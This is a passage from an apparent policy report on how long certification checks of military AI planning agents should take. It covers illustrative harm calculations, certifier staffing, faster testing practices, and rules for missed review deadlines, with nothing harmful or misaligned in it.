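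How long a check should last depends partly on how often new versions are worse than old ones. Suppose the force-allocation agent makes 200 proposals a day, and 20 in every 1,000 are seriously harmful. If a new version would cut that to 10, holding it back for 30 days exposes staff officers to 60 more harmful proposals. If the new version instead makes 30 harmful proposals in every 1,000, releasing it without a check produces 180 extra harmful proposals if nobody notices for 90 days. On these invented figures, a 30-day check that reliably catches bad versions is worthwhile if more than a quarter of new versions are worse. If the headquarters would notice a bad version within 30 days anyway, the check is worthwhile only if more than half are worse.

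This calculation applies to updates, where the headquarters can keep using the old version. When a headquarters is adopting its first agent, waiting leaves the staff without one, which may do more harm than waiting for an update. There is also more to find out, because nobody has seen the agent in use.

### How quickly could a certifier work?

A 30-day check seems possible for narrow claims. The illustrative test programme for the force-allocation agent needed about eight and a half days of simulation and 670 hours of reading. Ten full-time reviewers could do the reading in less than two weeks. The certifier would need the simulators, scenarios and reviewers in place before the new model arrived, so it would have to pay for them all year.

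Schmidt and Guertin suggest other ways to save time. Engineers could run automated tests after every software change and try new versions with a few users, provided they can withdraw them quickly. Operational testers could also accept good evidence from earlier developmental tests instead of repeating them. These changes would not satisfy Cohen and colleagues, who would forbid the most capable planning agents, but they would help with the agents that armed forces are buying now.

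Certification rules also have to cover missed deadlines. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill gives the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and lets the developer release it if the government doesn't finish in time. That protects companies from indefinite delay, but it would be a poor rule for a planning agent, because agents would be approved by default if the certifier was too understaffed to finish testing them. The headquarters should keep using the last approved version until the review is finished. A commander who urgently needs the new version could ask an authorised official to accept the risk in writing.
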